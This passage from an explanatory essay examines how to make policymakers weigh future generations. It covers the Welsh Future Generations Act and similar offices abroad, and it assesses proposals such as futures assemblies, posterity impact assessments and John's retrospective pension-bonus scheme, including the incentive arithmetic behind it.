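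It is hard to tell what would have happened in Wales without the Act. The Act took effect for dozens of bodies at once, and Brexit, the pandemic and a rise in the cost of living then disrupted their plans. Organisations that the Act does not cover make a poor comparison group, because some, such as universities and the Football Association of Wales, have adopted its ideas voluntarily.

The Welsh Government brought eight more bodies under the Act in 2024, and evaluators could compare their plans and budgets from before and after. The sample is small, and those bodies had probably adopted some of the Act's language already, but we would learn more from the comparison than from another round of testimony. A research fellow has designed a possible evaluation for the Welsh Government. The last government postponed the decision on whether to carry it out until after the May 2026 election.

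### The argument about teeth

Critics told the committee that the Act "lacks teeth". Wales Environment Link and Climate Cymru, both environmental campaign groups, pointed out that nobody has successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision. Food Sense Wales gave the example of failed attempts to stop new fast-food outlets. Even the Welsh Local Government Association, whose members would face tougher enforcement, complained that the Act specifies no consequences for bodies that fail to advance its goals.

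Defenders of the current approach think sanctions would undermine cooperation. Public bodies now go to the commissioner for help, and witnesses from the health service and the environmental regulator feared that stricter enforcement would make these bodies focus on mere compliance instead. Howe, Crompton and Jane Davidson, a former minister and one of the Act's original proponents, all preferred to encourage a change of culture.

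Box-ticking already happens, which weakens this defence. Climate Cymru said that work under the Act often amounts to a "tick-box" exercise. Peter Davies, a former Sustainable Development Commissioner, described bodies that satisfy the Act through a process separate from their real planning. But sanctions would not necessarily fix this, because a body that fears a lawsuit may just produce better paperwork.

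The courts may already have a limited role. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, told the committee that some of the Act's duties, including the duty to take account of the five ways of working, look suitable for judicial review. In a judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. These duties concern procedure, so a judge might tell the council to reconsider its decision on the swimming pool but could not order it to keep the pool open.

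Opinion was fairly evenly split, and the committee proposed a compromise. It rejected making the commissioner a regulator, but asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals. Howe had suggested a narrower power to go to court when a body fails to comply with a section 20 review. Her version would be easier for a judge to apply, because a court can tell fairly easily whether a body has done what a review required. It is harder to judge whether a decision conflicts with the Act's goals. A new road might make Wales more prosperous but less resilient, and the Act does not rank those goals.

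The committee also worried about the office's independence. Ministers choose the commissioner and control the budget, so an outspoken commissioner has to criticise the people who fund the office. A change in accounting rules has also stopped the office from saving reserves to pay for section 20 reviews. The committee wanted the accounting problem solved immediately. It also asked the next government to consider giving the Senedd control of the appointment and funding by early 2029, in time for Walker's successor.

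Those choices now fall to Plaid Cymru, which formed a government after the May 2026 election and had one of the committee's six members. The committee asked for draft findings from a review of the Act by June 2027 and for changes to take effect before the 2030 election. Meanwhile, the government faces pressure on policy from outside as well as from Walker. After the government's first 100 days, Buckland-Jones (2026), who leads policy work at the conservation group WWF Cymru, asked in *What has Plaid Cymru achieved for the environment* whether it was doing enough.

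### How other countries' offices compare

Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched 84 countries and territories that Freedom House rates as free and found 25 bodies that represent future generations. Some are independent guardians chosen for their expertise, as in Wales. Others are advisory or coordinating bodies made up of politicians or officials, or councils of interest groups concerned with sustainable development. Rose calls them proxies because they can't ask future people what they want and have to construct an account of it. For example, the foreword to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) is attributed to Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050.

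Rose found that these bodies can usually voice the interests of future generations but often cannot do much when governments ignore them. He calls a power "hard" if it stops the recipient from ignoring the body, such as a right to sue, a veto that delays legislation, or a recommendation that the recipient must answer in writing with reasons for any departure. By that standard, a section 20 review comes close to a hard power because it requires a written response, although Walker described his post to the Senedd committee as "the weakest type of Commissioner role". Rose rated formal powers, so his comparison does not show which bodies have changed policy.

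International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reached a similar view. In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) write that most dedicated institutions rely on advocacy, reporting and bringing people together. They recommend giving these institutions legal protection, independence, clear but flexible mandates and strong networks across politics and civil society. Their evidence comes from documents, databases of climate laws and expert interviews, which are better suited to studying how such bodies work than to measuring their effects.

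### Do strong offices die young?

Israel gave its office more power than Wales did. The Knesset, its parliament, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. According to a Knesset document that Rose quotes, the commissioner could examine any legislation and appear before the relevant committee if the legislation might harm future people, for instance through pollution or damage to pension funds. The commissioner could also delay legislation. The post lasted one term, until 2006. Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, two academics who gave evidence to the Senedd committee, cited it as a warning against making commissioners too powerful.

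According to Rose, the Knesset left the post empty while the law that created it remained in force, so the office ended without a repeal or a public vote. The Speaker was supposed to appoint a commissioner, with the agreement of a parliamentary committee, from at least two candidates nominated by a separate public committee. This complicates the Welsh proposal to move appointments to the Senedd, because parliamentary control did not save the Israeli post.

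Hungary's parliament had a separate ombudsman for future generations from 2008 until 2012, when the post was made a deputy position under a general ombudsman for fundamental rights. Hungary was adopting a new constitution at the time and merged its specialist ombudsmen into a single office, so the post might have lost its independence even if its powers had been trivial. The change is therefore not clearly a second case of a strong office provoking a backlash, as some people believe.

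The theory that power shortens an office's life fits Israel, whose strong office disappeared, and Wales, whose weak one has survived for ten years. It does not fit France, whose Council for the Rights of Future Generations had only an advisory role but also went unstaffed while its founding documents remained valid. Hungary is ambiguous.

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of power from that of cost, a change of government, an unpopular officeholder or a weak legal foundation. It is still plausible that power matters, because politicians have more reason to get rid of an official who can obstruct them. More generally, a short-sighted parliament seems unlikely to create a strong guardian of the future, or to keep one. *Evaluating the Bootstrap Objection to Institutional Responses to Democratic Myopia* examines this puzzle by comparing institutions. Rose (2024), in *Can we represent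 future generations in myopic democracies?*, also considers whether such guardians are feasible and can last.

Survival is a poor measure of success, since a weak office may last because it bothers nobody. The way an office ends may depend less on its powers than on how easily politicians can let it lapse. If Israeli law had kept the commissioner in post until a successor took over, the Knesset would have had to vote to end the role.

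## What other reforms could make policymakers weigh the distant future?

John and MacAskill read the short lives of the Israeli and Hungarian offices as a warning against giving a new body too much power too soon. Three of their four proposals (research bodies inside government, posterity impact assessments and futures assemblies) would therefore only inform or advise. They think governments could adopt these now. The fourth, a legislative chamber for people not yet born, might take decades or centuries to achieve. John has since designed a system of delayed bonuses that would give members of such bodies a selfish reason to consider the long term.

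### Finding out what a law will do

Research bodies inside government would address ignorance about the future by publishing regular reports on long-term trends, summarising existing research for legislators, estimating the effects of policies and pointing out problems that politicians have no electoral reason to raise. John and MacAskill want these bodies to set their own agenda, and suggest that professional associations could choose the researchers instead of politicians.

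The US Congress once had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995 on subjects from health science to space technology. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and according to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. But a useful report doesn't necessarily lead anyone to take a longer view. Congress also abolished the office even though it had no formal powers, which counts against the theory that weak bodies are safe from abolition.

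In 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel questioned the proposals from the perspective of public choice, the branch of economics that treats politicians, officials and lobbyists as self-interested. Riedel asked what would stop interest groups from capturing the research bodies, and why universities could not do the work with grants. John replied that governments already have more expertise than they can absorb and need a small, trusted body to turn it into something readable. He said an outside institute would find it harder to build the necessary working relationships, and that interest groups already capture academics and private institutes. Choosing researchers by lot or through professional associations, and changing the leadership often, should make capture harder. But professional associations also have their own interests. An association of civil engineers, for example, might support building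 dams more than the public does.

Legislators can ignore good research, but posterity impact assessments would put some pressure on them. Anyone proposing a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to publish a statement of its long-run effects. The model is the environmental impact assessment, which many governments require of developers and public agencies, along with a plan for reducing any harm. John and MacAskill want assessors to look as far ahead as they can foresee the law making any difference, and to give later welfare the same weight as present welfare. If assessors instead discounted welfare by 3% a year, 100 deaths 200 years from now would count for about a quarter of one death today.

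Sponsors of a harmful law could face only embarrassment, or they could have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. The closest precedent is a bill that Lord Bird introduced in the British House of Lords. It would have required public bodies to assess how their proposals would affect people at least 25 years ahead, or explain why they did not need to. Other reformers can copy the bill's wording, but there are no results to study.

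Riedel objected that people would use posterity assessments to obstruct projects. Opponents of a building project already use environmental assessments to delay it for unrelated reasons, though people can often check the forecasts in those assessments within a few years. With posterity assessments, residents who dislike the noise of a new railway could demand a study of its effects in 2150, and nobody could prove the study wrong.

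John called this the "trickiest" of Riedel's points. He suggested that a national legislature could assess proposals more carefully than a local planning office, since it has more money and fewer proposals. An independent research body could also do the assessments instead of politicians, but he remained unsure how to prevent obstruction. Another safeguard would be to have one agency enforce the requirement instead of the courts. Ministers could then dismiss the agency's head for unreasonable rulings, but they could also do so for inconvenient ones.

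### Citizens chosen by lot

Information does not help much if politicians have good reasons to ignore it. Members of a futures assembly would advise on long-term policy without having to win elections, satisfy donors or please a party. John and MacAskill propose 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens, who would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary, call their own experts and choose their own topics. The government could reject their advice, but doing so would hurt its reputation somewhat.

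No government has created a permanent assembly of this kind, though many have held temporary ones. Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, established in 2016, considered subjects including abortion, climate change and population ageing. Its work led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and it shaped the country's Climate Action Plan. In Britain's later assembly on climate policy, 98% of members said they had understood almost everything others in their discussion groups said, and 94% felt that people who disagreed with them had treated them with respect.

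The Irish case is good evidence that randomly chosen citizens can influence a government, but weaker evidence that they will favour people not yet born, because Ireland's assembly had no mandate to do so and its most famous recommendation concerned the rights of living women. Riedel asked what would make members serve future people when nobody enforces the instruction to do so. John answered that most people already care somewhat about the future. He argued that the assembly's role is to remove the elections, fundraising and party conflict that stop politicians from acting on that concern, not to make people care more.

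That answer depends on how people behave when someone asks them to represent the future, which researchers have tested.

### Speaking for an imaginary generation

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed an approach called Future Design, in which some participants in a decision speak for an "imaginary future generation". *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested it with groups of three people, each group standing for one generation. Each group had ten minutes to discuss two options. One paid the group more but permanently reduced what later groups could earn, while the other paid less and left later groups unharmed. For example, using invented figures, a group could take £30 and make its successors £10 poorer, or take £20 and leave them no worse off.

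Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the sustainable option. When one of the three members had the job of representing future generations, 60% did.

Some of that increase may come from one member's guaranteed vote rather than from persuasion. If each person in a group of three has a 35% chance of favouring the sustainable option and the majority decides, about 28% of groups will choose it. If one member always supports it, only one of the other two has to agree, and the figure rises to 58%. Real groups talk before they decide, so this is only a benchmark. An effect that came from guaranteed votes would still help in a futures assembly, where every member would have the role, but would help less in a cabinet that gave the future one seat.

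Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, had participants play alone rather than in groups, each as one person in a line of generations. Before deciding, some of them imagined belonging to the next generation and stated what they would ask of the present one. Everyone then made choices in 36 situations, only one of which was real and affected their earnings. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, review this research and report that the exercise made people 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option. The effect is smaller than in the groups, but vote counting can't explain it because each participant decided alone.

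Other results are mixed. In Bangladesh, imaginary future generations changed decisions in rural areas but had little effect in cities. Another study found no increase in people's willingness to donate to environmental organisations.

Kuo and colleagues also ran an online survey experiment in Taiwan in late 2021, which received 950 valid responses. Half the respondents answered five open questions about the lives of future generations and took on the role of people from those generations. This raised the probability that they would choose a carbon tax over the country's existing subsidy for renewable power by 11%. Nobody paid the tax, and respondents may have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for. The second problem affects the whole literature, but it perhaps matters less than usual here, since the organisers of a futures assembly would also tell members what they hoped they would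 do.

In *Bequeathing Sustainable Natural Environments and Sustainable Societies to Future Generations* (2018), Saijo describes taking the method to several local governments. But the experiments last minutes or hours, and it is unclear whether someone who sits in an assembly for two years, while being lobbied, would still think like a person from 2080 by the end.

### A chamber with a veto

John and MacAskill's fourth proposal would have the lower house of parliament look after people alive today and the upper house look after all future generations. A bill would need the consent of both. Most members of the upper house would be randomly selected citizens, perhaps with some randomly selected experts. They would set measurable long-term targets together with an independent research institution and work towards them, and the size of their pensions would depend on how things turned out decades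 later.

Such a chamber has no precedent, and John and MacAskill call it speculative. The main objection is that it would let unelected people block laws that voters want. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Even if they are right, citizens who reject longtermism would have to live under the veto. John and MacAskill would limit the chamber's power with a constitution that protects the rights of present and future people, and they point out that it could not pass laws alone. But its veto could still do a lot of damage. For example, if it blocked every budget that involved borrowing, the lower house would have to accept its terms or shut down public services.

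Future people could not restrain the chamber either. In *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, Setälä (2024) argues that their representation will probably remain inadequate because they cannot hold their representatives accountable as living people can. Constituents can vote out a member of parliament who betrays them, but people living in the 23rd century will have no way to punish a representative who neglects their interests today.

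### Answering to the next assembly

John's *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* proposes a way to hold policymakers accountable to future generations. A version of the paper appears in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The scheme would create an advisory futures assembly, which needs no veto, with 100 to 600 members who serve a single term of three to five years. Thirty years after they sit, a later assembly would decide how large a bonus to add to their pensions.

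An assembly that sat in 2030 would therefore answer to one in 2060, a much longer horizon than an election provides. John extends the horizon by making the judges answerable too. The 2090 assembly would set the 2060 assembly's bonus, based partly on how well the 2060 assembly had judged the 2030 one. The 2060 assembly would then have a reason to reward decisions that people in 2090 will be glad of. The 2030 assembly can foresee this, so it has a reason to care about 2090, and the 2090 assembly in turn has to please the one in 2120.

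Members of each assembly would spend about a year learning the job, largely by studying what their predecessors did, and archivists would record every decision to help them. Each assembly would inherit a scorecard, which it could revise, with measures that might include unemployment, carbon dioxide levels or the number of nuclear weapons. John leaves open whether to score results or judgement. For example, if an assembly persuades the government to stockpile vaccines and no pandemic comes, the stockpile looks wasteful, although the advice may have been excellent.

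The chain also has a problem if everyone knows which assembly will be the last. Nobody will judge that assembly, so it has no financial reason to judge fairly. The assembly before it can foresee this, so it has no financial reason to judge fairly either, and the same applies to every earlier assembly back to 2030. John suggests that people might trust the last assembly to be fair without payment, as they trust juries, or that the scheme could have no fixed end, so that each assembly thinks it likely enough that others will follow.

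### How large must the bonus be?

The economist Charlotte Siegmann works out the conditions for the open-ended version in an appendix to John's chapter. She treats each assembly as a single decision-maker who chooses between a long-term and a short-term policy. Three quantities matter:

- C is what the long-term policy costs the decision-maker personally, for example in popularity.
- 1−δ is the share of a later reward's value that survives impatience, the risk of dying first and the risk that someone repeals the scheme.
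- γ is the satisfaction an auditor gets from each pound she gives to her predecessors.

Suppose C is £10,000, 1−δ is 0.4, and auditors can always see which policy their predecessors chose. A bonus paid in 30 years is worth 40% of its face value today, so it must be at least £10,000 ÷ 0.4 = £25,000. If auditors could identify the policy only half the time and paid the bonus whenever they were unsure, policymakers who chose the short-term policy would often receive it too, and the bonus would have to double to £50,000.

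Suppose the 2030 assembly chooses the short-term policy and asks for its £25,000 bonus anyway. The money isn't the auditor's, and she may enjoy being generous. With γ at 0.1, paying the undeserved bonus gives her satisfaction worth £2,500. To make her refuse, the 2090 assembly must offer her a reward for honest judging that is worth £2,500 to her now, which means £2,500 ÷ 0.4 = £6,250.

But the 2090 auditor might enjoy handing over that £6,250 even if the 2060 auditor had given in. That satisfaction would be worth £625 to her, so she needs the prospect of £1,562.50 from 2120 to make her refuse. The ratio of each further reward to the one before is γ ÷ (1−δ), which is a quarter in this case. If γ is 0.5, the ratio is 1.25 and the rewards grow.

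| What must be on offer | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for long-term policy in 2030 | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| Reward for refusing an undeserved bonus in 2060 | £6,250 | £31,250 |
| Reward for judging the 2060 auditor honestly in 2090 | £1,562.50 | £39,062.50 |
| Reward for judging the 2090 auditor honestly in 2120 | £390.63 | £48,828.13 |

In the right-hand column, the required reward passes £230,000 after ten steps, or 300 years, and keeps rising. Nobody would believe a promise to pay such sums indefinitely. Once auditors stop believing it, they have no reason to refuse undeserved bonuses, so the 2030 assembly has no reason to earn its bonus. This is why Siegmann requires γ to be less than 1−δ.

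John thinks the condition is realistic because people generally value their own money at least several times as much as a stranger's. He may be right about generosity, but γ covers any benefit to the auditor. If retired members secretly promised the auditor half of every undeserved bonus, γ would be at least 0.5.

The other side of the condition, 1−δ, is also fragile. Someone who discounts money by 3% a year values a payment in 30 years at 41% of its face value, before accounting for other risks. If they have an 80% chance of living to collect it and the scheme has a 70% chance of surviving, 1−δ falls to about 0.23. The bonus must then be about £43,000, and γ must stay below 0.23.

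Treating the assembly as one person also ignores how little influence each member has over the outcome. Suppose a member loses £10,000 for voting the right way, perhaps because a future employer objects, but has only a one-in-twenty chance of changing the outcome. Her bonus would then have to be £500,000. A secret ballot would avoid most of the £10,000 loss, but later auditors would know less about what each member did.

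### The corrupt equilibrium

Even when the bonuses are large enough, they only ensure that each assembly does what it expects the next one to reward. Suppose every assembly chooses short-term policies and still pays its predecessors in full. An assembly that expects this to continue gains nothing by acting differently, because it will get its bonus anyway. Both this pattern and the far-sighted one are therefore equilibria, meaning that no assembly can do better by changing its behavior alone.

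John gives three reasons to expect the far-sighted pattern. People tend to find it rewarding to carry out the mandate of their office, which here is to look ahead. The far-sighted pattern is also the only one that anyone will explain to new members, which makes it a Schelling point, a solution people settle on because each expects the others to. Finally, the public would repeal the scheme if it were openly corrupt, and members would then lose their bonuses.

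The first reason has some support from the imaginary-generation experiments, and the second seems right when the scheme is new and there is no corrupt tradition to copy. The threat of repeal is less reassuring. Voters in 2060 might well punish an assembly that rewarded its predecessors for leaving those voters worse off, but they have much less reason to object if both assemblies neglected the year 2300. The scheme could therefore end up protecting only the next few decades without any obvious sign of failure. John also recommends that special auditors still assess and pay former members if a legislature repeals the scheme. This protects honest members from a hostile government, but it weakens the threat of repeal unless the auditors refuse to pay corrupt members.

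No government has tried anything like this, and John suggests starting with small experiments on cooperation between generations. He thinks the scheme might make policymakers consider the next hundred to thousand years but is very unlikely to make them consider the next million. This is a serious limitation for longtermists, because most of the people who will ever live may be born more than a thousand years from now. He answers in part that near and distant generations want many of the same things, such as knowledge, a habitable environment and human survival. Where their interests differ, he expects the scheme to fail the more distant generations. He also suggests narrower incentives aimed at dangers that threaten both, especially catastrophes that would permanently end civilisation.
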